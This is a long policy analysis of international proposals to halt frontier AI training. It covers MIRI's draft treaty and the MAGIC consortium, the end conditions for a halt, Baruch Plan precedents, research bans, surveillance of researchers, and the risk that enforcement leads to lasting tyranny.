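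Supporters of a single project reply that much of the danger comes from competition. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", meaning that safer designs are slower to develop and less capable. A company that accepts these drawbacks loses customers to one that doesn't, a problem a monopoly wouldn't have. A single project could also stop at a warning sign without worrying that a rival would carry on.

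A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose five competing companies each trained a dangerous model, and each run had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If a single consortium trained one such model instead, with the same care, the risk would be 10%. Without competitors, the consortium might work more carefully and reduce the risk to 2%. If nobody trained such a model, the risk would be zero for as long as the halt lasted.

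So the reply is a good argument against a race but a weak one against a halt, unless the halt is likely to collapse. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing back into the five-company race would have a total risk of 5% of 41%, or about 2%, the same as the careful consortium. The careless consortium would be better only if the halt had more than a 24% chance of collapsing. The probabilities are invented, and a consortium could collapse too, which might be worse because its members would leave with knowledge of stronger systems. But people have a reason to prefer an exempt project if they expect rival states to cheat or quit, and a halt if they expect a laboratory to fail however careful it is.

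None of this reduces the power of the laboratory. Scher and colleagues fear that a small group would control a private company's superintelligence. If the laboratory's models obeyed it, the consortium's managers, or whichever governments appointed them, would have the same kind of control. Careful work would make this outcome more likely, because it would improve the consortium's chances of building a powerful system that follows instructions. Members could try to prevent abuse by each keeping the power to halt the project, as *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes for a central computing organization, but MAGIC's secrecy rules would make it hard for them to know when to use it.

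### Who decides that the halt is over

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open to debate:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and proliferation.
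- A globally monitored project exists that would develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and stability between states. The last of MIRI's own conditions would bring back something like MAGIC, so the two plans differ partly in timing. MAGIC would open its laboratory as soon as the ban began, while MIRI would first want evidence that such a laboratory could succeed.

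The draft does not assign anyone to certify that these conditions are true. In practice the Council would decide, because raising the cap permanently requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either government could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, even if every scientist and every other country thought it safe to proceed. Each would have a strong incentive to judge the evidence by its own prospects, finding it unconvincing if it expected to fall behind once training resumed and sufficient if it expected to win.

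The frustrated government could not legally escape the cap by leaving the agreement, since it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. But if both sides are nuclear powers, a veto that one regards as selfish could lead it to defy the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues also foresee that fear could end the halt, as leaders weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

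Drafters could reverse the default, so that the cap expired after a fixed period unless the Council renewed it. Since both of the Council's members would have to agree, either could then end the cap by refusing to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and the countries without nuclear weapons gave up the bargaining power that another expiry date would have provided. A similar vote on the AI cap would give countries outside the Council some influence over its end. MIRI's review conferences would not, since they can only assess how the agreement is working.

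In Miotti's draft treaty, the agency that could lift the moratorium would judge whether it could safely build human-level AI itself. MAGIC would also judge whether its own systems were safe enough to move to the next stage. Either body would know more about the evidence than any outsider, but each would be judging its own work, and approval would make it much more powerful. A separate certifier would have less to gain from approval, but it would need access to the laboratory's secrets and staff of its own who could understand them.

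### The race on the day the cap ends

The countries with the most chips would still have them when a halt ended. The two Council members would know the end date before anyone else because they would have set it. The next table is for a world with 17.1 million H100-equivalents, 72% of them in the United States's hands and 10% in China's, where each country puts all its chips into a single run at half speed. No real run could use so many scattered chips, so the ratios matter more than the times.

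| New limit | United States | China | Country with 0.1% of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 27 minutes | 3.3 hours | 14 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 hours | 33 hours | 4.5 months |
| 10^28 FLOP (or no limit) | 19 days | 4.5 months | 37 years |

If the Council abolished the cap in one step, the United States could finish a training run of 10^28 FLOP almost four months before China. That lead could matter a great deal if the new model sped up research on the next one, but it might not matter if AI improved slowly afterwards.

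The leaders' advantage would be smaller if the Council raised the limit tenfold at a time and waited between steps. At 10^25 FLOP, even the small country could train a model of the maximum size in two weeks. A six-month wait before the next step would let it catch up and give inspectors time to study the new models before anyone built larger ones. But the United States could still run many more copies of its model, and the small country could not keep up once the limit rose above 10^26 FLOP.

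The size of the jump would depend partly on chip production during the halt, which MIRI's Council could limit. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold during a twenty-year halt, each time in the table would fall by nine-tenths, and the first unrestricted models could be far larger than anything researchers had studied. If a single globally monitored project went first, it might avoid a race between nations. That would again raise the question of who controls the consortium, with a laboratory about to build the system that the halt had postponed.

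### Does MIRI's plan have an exit?

Some people who want a slow, supervised build-up of AI, which *AI 2040: Plan A* later set out, complain that MIRI has no exit plan. They object most to the ban on research into better AI methods. Safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models and can use them as assistants, so a ban that keeps models weak would also slow the work that is supposed to end the halt. Some of these critics have run war games of long international pauses, in which the agreement often broke down. They argue that if a halt is likely to fail within a few decades, researchers should use it to make progress quickly, with the strongest AI systems they can be confident of controlling.

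Defenders of MIRI's plan answer that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules, and that its members could approve new development once someone made a credible case that it was safe. They say that choosing the exact test now would mean guessing at science nobody has done yet. They also see less difference between the plans than the critics do, because a council that began to approve larger models would be running something close to Plan A. MIRI's timetable partly supports them. Its fifth stage is for solving alignment and the social problems around superintelligence, and its sixth is for building superintelligence safely, but the plan describes the sixth stage in a single sentence.

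Scher and colleagues defend a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders who had prepared for a halt lasting decades could still choose to end it sooner. They doubt that early AI systems could do the alignment research for humans, since systems weak enough to be safe might not solve the problem, and stronger ones might not be safe.

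The critics are right that MIRI's conditions would be hard to meet under MIRI's own rules. Years of successful work on models below 10^24 FLOP might not convince anyone that the same methods would control a system a million times larger. The technical body could grant carveouts for larger safety experiments, and defenders imagine a government research team petitioning for more compute after independent scientists confirmed the need. But the plan would then depend on exempt projects, and the two governments would choose whose researchers could study the strongest models. The same problem would arise sooner under Plan A, which lets some laboratories keep advancing from the start.

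### What the Baruch Plan asked of the Soviet Union

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect and license all other atomic activities. It would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to detect violations. The authority would in effect have been an exempt project, and MAGIC would have much the same relationship to its members.

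The difficulty was that the United States would keep its bombs, its factories and its knowledge of how to make weapons until the authority was working and countries had agreed on punishments for violators. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the remaining information. Baruch set no date for any of this. He also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, but it kept building more and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July.

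Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch spoke. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them all within three months, and would work out the methods of control separately. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's order foreign inspectors could survey its uranium and factories while the United States still had the bomb. It expected a Western majority to run the authority, and it would have no veto to protect itself. It was also building its own bomb, which it would have had to abandon while the American monopoly continued for an unknown period. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

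Guerreschi, who leads a campaign group called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants to avoid these mistakes with a better way of negotiating. He believes the United States and China have a narrow but real chance of agreeing on a treaty, and that a well-designed one would probably prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism. His group exists to promote such a treaty, so his confidence is not independent evidence that one would work.

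MIRI's draft meets several of the Soviet objections. The United States and China would each have a veto, so no hostile majority could outvote China. They would stop large training runs at the same time and declare their chips within the same 120 days. The United States would keep its better existing models and its much larger stock of chips, but neither side could continue the forbidden activity during a transition, as the United States could have under Baruch's plan. MAGIC is closer to Baruch's plan. Its supporters expect it to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and they don't say when companies would hand over their models and methods to the consortium. Until the handover, China would have accepted the limit while American companies still held the strongest models.

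A follower's decision would depend partly on how long such a transition lasted compared with the time it needed to catch up alone. The Soviet Union needed about three years, and Baruch could not promise that the transition would end sooner. China may be only about seven months behind, so it has less reason to accept a long transition in which the United States keeps its lead. But MIRI estimates that finding the smaller chip clusters would take two years, and an American government would be reluctant to share its best models before inspectors had finished the search.

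## Research bans, surveillance and the risk of lasting tyranny

During a long halt, governments would also have to police their own researchers, because a better training method could make the cap ineffective even if everyone obeyed it. MIRI's draft treaty would make some AI research illegal, have officials interview the people able to do it, and protect colleagues who report them. MIRI expects this to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. Critics of a long pause fear that the policing would spread to everyone with a computer and lead to a permanent worldwide police state. How far it spread would depend mostly on whether the research ban worked, and ending it would depend on each country's courts, legislatures and journalists. In some countries, these would offer very little protection.

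### What researchers would have to give up

Article VIII of the draft divides restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work. A Research Controls division in the treaty's technical body would decide which category research falls into and could later change the boundary. It would be illegal to conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or to supply tools or chips for it. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with machine learning but want to be able to add other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

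Suppose a doctoral student in Canada, working on one server with eight H100s, accidentally finds a way to train language models with a third of the usual compute. Her method would probably fall under the ban on research that dramatically reduces the compute needed. Article IX requires governments to set up a secure channel for accidental discoveries, so she would report it there, and Canada would share the report with the Research Controls division. She could not put the method in her thesis, and her supervisor could not teach it.

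The United States and China would get her method too, since the technical body passes everything on to them. Over twenty years they could build a collection of banned discoveries that nobody else was allowed to see. They could not legally use these discoveries either while the agreement held, but if it collapsed, they would start the new race with methods their rivals had never read about.

The draft does not settle whether Canada could punish a researcher for an accidental violation. Governments would have to set penalties that fit the offense and are severe enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and in a footnote they suggest that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Director-General could also use emergency powers to change the boundaries of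 restricted research, so a legal experiment could become a crime from one day to the next.

A gentler method has also been proposed, which is to pay researchers to do other work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, a small sum compared with the cost of the data centers they now use. It would also make the researchers financially dependent on the governments monitoring them.

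### How many people would come under watch

The estimate of thousands to tens of thousands is one choice from a very wide range. Scher and colleagues give rough sizes for several groups:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
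| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The case for watching only the first few groups is that very few people have the skills to advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. But it also cites an analysis of the methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is a tenth of the amount that requires approval under MIRI's draft, and the student's server could do it in 35 hours. Scher calls a cluster of this size effectively undetectable.

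Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so someone trying to push the frontier would usually need bigger clusters to find out which ideas were good, and that would expose them to inspectors. This supports the smaller estimate for people who could build a dangerous system, but not for people who might discover something that helps.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check one another's compliance with a research ban. He doesn't recommend all of them and thinks some might prove undesirable. The measures vary widely in how many people they would affect.

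| Measure | Who would come under it | Existing practice he cites |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, perhaps with lie detectors | Researchers with rare skills, and officials who might know of secret projects | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff, and the CIA gives its employees polygraph tests |
| Monitoring software on work devices, and offices without personal phones | Staff of organizations declared to be high-risk | Secure rooms for classified work |
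| Review of research before publication | The same organizations, and high-risk researchers | Nuclear secrecy law |
| Sting operations | Researchers willing to join a secret project, and chip owners willing to supply one | Drug and terrorism cases |
| Software that reads prompts and answers | Everyone who uses AI on a monitored chip | AI companies' own filters for misuse |

The headcount is a poor measure for the last row because it counts only researchers, while software that looked for banned research in AI conversations would have to read everybody's. Scher thinks governments may need such software because AI systems are likely to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. He wants it to protect privacy by default and to involve a human reviewer only when necessary. If people made a billion requests a day and the software wrongly flagged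 one in 100,000, reviewers would still receive 10,000 innocent conversations a day, some of them about illnesses, marriages or politics.

Interviews would affect far fewer people but could harm them more. The US National Research Council reviewed polygraphs in 2003, and Scher concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Suppose a government tested 10,000 researchers, 20 of whom were breaking the ban, with a test that caught 80% of violators and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 violators and 998 innocent people. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but 98% of those investigated in this example would be innocent.

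### The argument that a long pause leads to tyranny

Critics claim that enforcing a long halt would take sweeping powers, that officials would use those powers for other purposes, and that nobody would be able to take the powers back. Each claim could be true even if the next is false.

Critics argue that only something close to a world government could enforce an AI ban for decades. One reason is that the price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban on chip production made chips eleven times as expensive, the old price would return in seven to ten years, provided that progress continued at that pace. Many improvements in AI methods also come from small experiments and open papers, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to control what researchers tell one another. Critics add that a human brain runs on about 12 watts, which suggests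 that human-level intelligence need not require a data center. They also note that rich countries have failed to eliminate tax havens although they agree on the need, and that the rewards for defecting from an AI ban could be much larger.

Critics expect monitoring powers to spread because AI chips are useful for nearly everything. Uranium provides electricity, but inspectors can track it without watching the households that use the power. AI chips serve their users directly, and critics with experience in chip policy say nobody has found a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. A government that could see and stop all of that activity would be tempted to use that control against opponents. Critics think this is especially dangerous while democratic institutions are weakening.

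Temporary measures sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended some nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out of nuclear power. An AI pause could become permanent in the same way because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Restarting would also look more frightening every year. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause and 256 times higher after twenty, and leaders who feared a sudden jump in AI would have a reason to extend the pause again.

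Biologists lifted most of their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments within about a year, after agreeing on safety guidelines. They could show by experiment that the work was less dangerous than they had feared. AI researchers could not run equivalent experiments under MIRI's proposed halt, because they would have to train the kind of model it forbids.

Some critics consider a permanent global dictatorship at least as bad as human extinction, because it could include vast suffering and no outside country would be left to overthrow it. Others would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but find the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract. This second group disagrees with MIRI largely about how dangerous AI is.

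Small changes in the assumed probabilities can decide whether a halt is worth the risk of tyranny. In MIRI's example, the risk of extinction is 10%. If a halt removed all of that risk, and permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, the halt would be worth it only if its risk of tyranny were below 10%. That risk would be 6.4% if each of the critics' three claims had a 40% chance of being true given the ones before it, and 12.5% if each had a 50% chance. This rough comparison leaves out the risk of tyranny without a treaty, although only the difference between the two risks should count against the halt. Scher and colleagues think the risk is much greater without a treaty, since a private company could build an obedient superintelligence.

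### Whether the burden stays narrow

MIRI and Aguirre both expect the controls to affect few people, but Aguirre predicts in *Keep the Future Human* that people will still object over privacy and surveillance. Scher and colleagues hope the research ban can be narrow outside AI, even if it has to be fairly broad within AI.

The number of people affected would rise if the dangerous amount of compute kept falling. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose that algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion, from the threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses. The size of cluster that inspectors need to find, which starts at 16 H100s, would then shrink much more slowly:

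| Research effort that continues | Time until a single H100 is as dangerous as 16 were |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 25 years |
| 1% | 250 years |

Progress might not slow in proportion to the cut in researchers. The remaining tenth could still work on the best ideas first, and if they kept up a third of the old pace, they would need less than eight years. AI systems doing research on hidden chips could shorten that further.

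Strictly policing a few thousand researchers could spare everybody else, because inspectors would have no need to look at home computers if the research ban worked. If it failed completely, the cap would soon be useless and governments might abandon it. Critics should most fear a partial failure, with progress slow enough that governments kept trying to enforce the cap but fast enough that they had to inspect more people every year. MIRI's draft sets no minimum for the limit on unregistered chips. A minimum would help to keep the regime narrow, though the agreement would have to end if fewer chips than that ever became enough to build dangerous AI.

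Governments might have to monitor small clusters even if training methods stopped improving. MIRI researcher Robi Rahman simulated training spread over many linked sites. He found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to trigger monitoring, according to MIRI's summary of its July 2026 workshop papers. Passing 10^26 FLOP this way would take less than $4 billion of hardware. Few actors other than states and the largest companies could pay that, but passing lower thresholds would cost less. The countermeasures include limits on unregistered hardware, which would bring more small owners under the rules.

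Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that delay would make restraint harder or even impossible, as chips spread, methods improve and developers release catastrophically dangerous models. People may not recognize the point of no return when it comes, so he recommends acting early with measures that cost little now, including tracking chips, developing verification technology and sharing information between the United States and China. This is a good answer to the critics if the alternative to an early, light system is a late, harsh one. They could reply that a chip register is the first of the powers they expect to spread. But a register of large clusters doesn't give access to anyone's messages, so the fear of tyranny is a much weaker objection to it than to software that can read them.

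### What nuclear secrecy did to American scientists

Defenders of a pause point out that countries have controlled nuclear material for decades without creating a world government. MIRI's draft would not create one either. Each government would enforce the rules at home, and the United States and China would remain rivals with separate intelligence services, which makes a single global dictatorship less likely. But the rivalry would do little to protect their citizens, because neither power would have much reason to complain about repression by the other that kept the ban effective.

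The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, including ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves. Lawyers call this rule "born secret". Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that companies could build power plants, but the rule is still in force. Scher and colleagues present it as a precedent for restricting AI research.

In 1954 officials used the secrecy system against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and whose advice they disliked. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing that examined his left-wing associations and his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. He kept his academic post in Princeton but lost his role advising the government. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022.

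Secrecy rules also applied to people who had never held a clearance. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. An AI research ban would raise the same free speech question about the Canadian student's thesis if she worked in the United States.

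Cryptography is a closer parallel because its advances, like those in AI, are ideas that anyone can write down as mathematics or code. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and Scher and colleagues note hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he designed at his university. Officials withdrew the order within months after he made it public. Export rules also treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996.

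The United States eventually lifted most of its encryption controls, which is evidence against the claim that such powers are permanent. American software companies wanted to sell secure products, foreign competitors were already selling them, and courts were starting to treat computer code as speech. A worldwide AI ban would leave no legal foreign competitors, so one of the main pressures to relax the rules would be missing.

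These are a few well-known cases, and nobody can count the projects that scientists dropped. Secrecy harmed some scientists but did not turn the United States into a tyranny. Nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories, whereas AI researchers work for companies and universities, so the same rules would reach much further into private life.

### Who would regulate the regulators in China

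*A Narrow Path* would give national regulators the power to shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The plan relies on these regulators being independent of politicians. Analysts who have tested it against Chinese politics doubt that regulators there could stay independent, citing cases from other industries.

- China tried to create an independent regulator for electricity in the early 2000s, but it had difficulty acting against political and industrial interests.
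- In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before trading was due to begin. Enforcement was swift, but it followed political priorities more than settled rules.
- Between 2013 and 2017 officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by underreporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.
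- Pinduoduo, a large retailer, released an app that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data on its users. The company's internal oversight was too weak to prevent it.

An AI laboratory could benefit from all these weaknesses. Local leaders might shield it because it brought investment and prestige to the area, as the speech-technology company iFlytek does to Anhui province. The laboratory could train several models below the compute limit, formally pass an audit, and then merge them into a stronger model, if the merging methods worked well enough.

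The analysts recommend relying less on regulators' independence and more on competence and outside checks. They see China's civil nuclear industry as a model because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it alongside national agencies that the Communist Party controls. They also suggest using central inspectors who bypass local officials, and perhaps the Party committees that already exist inside companies, though they admit that more central control has its own risks.

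Those measures would probably improve compliance with the cap by strengthening the central government against provinces and private firms. A treaty could therefore become harder to evade in China while making the state more repressive, and foreign inspectors who measured only compute would report only the improved compliance.

MIRI's interview rules show the same tension. American and Chinese officials would question researchers, and a researcher's home government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect a Chinese scientist from bullying by an American inspector. But a scientist who wanted to reveal a secret state project would have to do so in front of an official from the government running it. MIRI's alternative is an anonymous reporting channel, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would help people who could leave the country.

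### Whether American institutions would do better

The United States has stronger courts and a freer press, but its regulators are open to political pressure too. Scher cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a precedent for auditors inside AI companies. Congress designed the commission to be independent, yet in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. A president could put the same pressure on an AI regulator to go easy on a favored company or punish one that had criticized him. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 came from an ordinary government department, which gave the company few reasons.

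Industry could also capture the regulator. Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human that AI companies tend to support regulation in general but oppose particular laws, and that most of them opposed California's SB 1047, a fairly mild AI safety bill. Under a research ban, their influence would be harder to see. The few people who could tell a banned method from a permitted one would mostly have worked at the leading companies, and the list of approved techniques would probably begin with methods those companies already used. A new company with an unusual method would have to convince regulators who had worked for its competitors that the method was harmless.

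American history supports the critics' claim that surveillance powers spread. Scher recommends that leaders order their staff to report secret AI projects, modeled on a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. The resulting files showed that the CIA had spied on American journalists and antiwar activists. After 2001, officials used an antiterrorism law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans with no connection to terrorism.

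In both cases the country later took back some of the power. Press reports and a Senate investigation led to a 1978 law that required court orders for much intelligence surveillance inside the United States, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. These reforms depended on a free press, an elected legislature and people willing to disclose secrets. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the phone records program in 2013, faces criminal charges and lives in Russia.

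Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards against this kind of abuse. They say these safeguards are likely to be possible, but most of the detail would be left to each country's laws. The draft agreement protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction, such as hidden chips or banned research. It would not clearly protect an official who revealed that the government was using researcher interviews to find a journalist's sources. MIRI could extend the protection to people who report abuses by the enforcers without weakening the halt.
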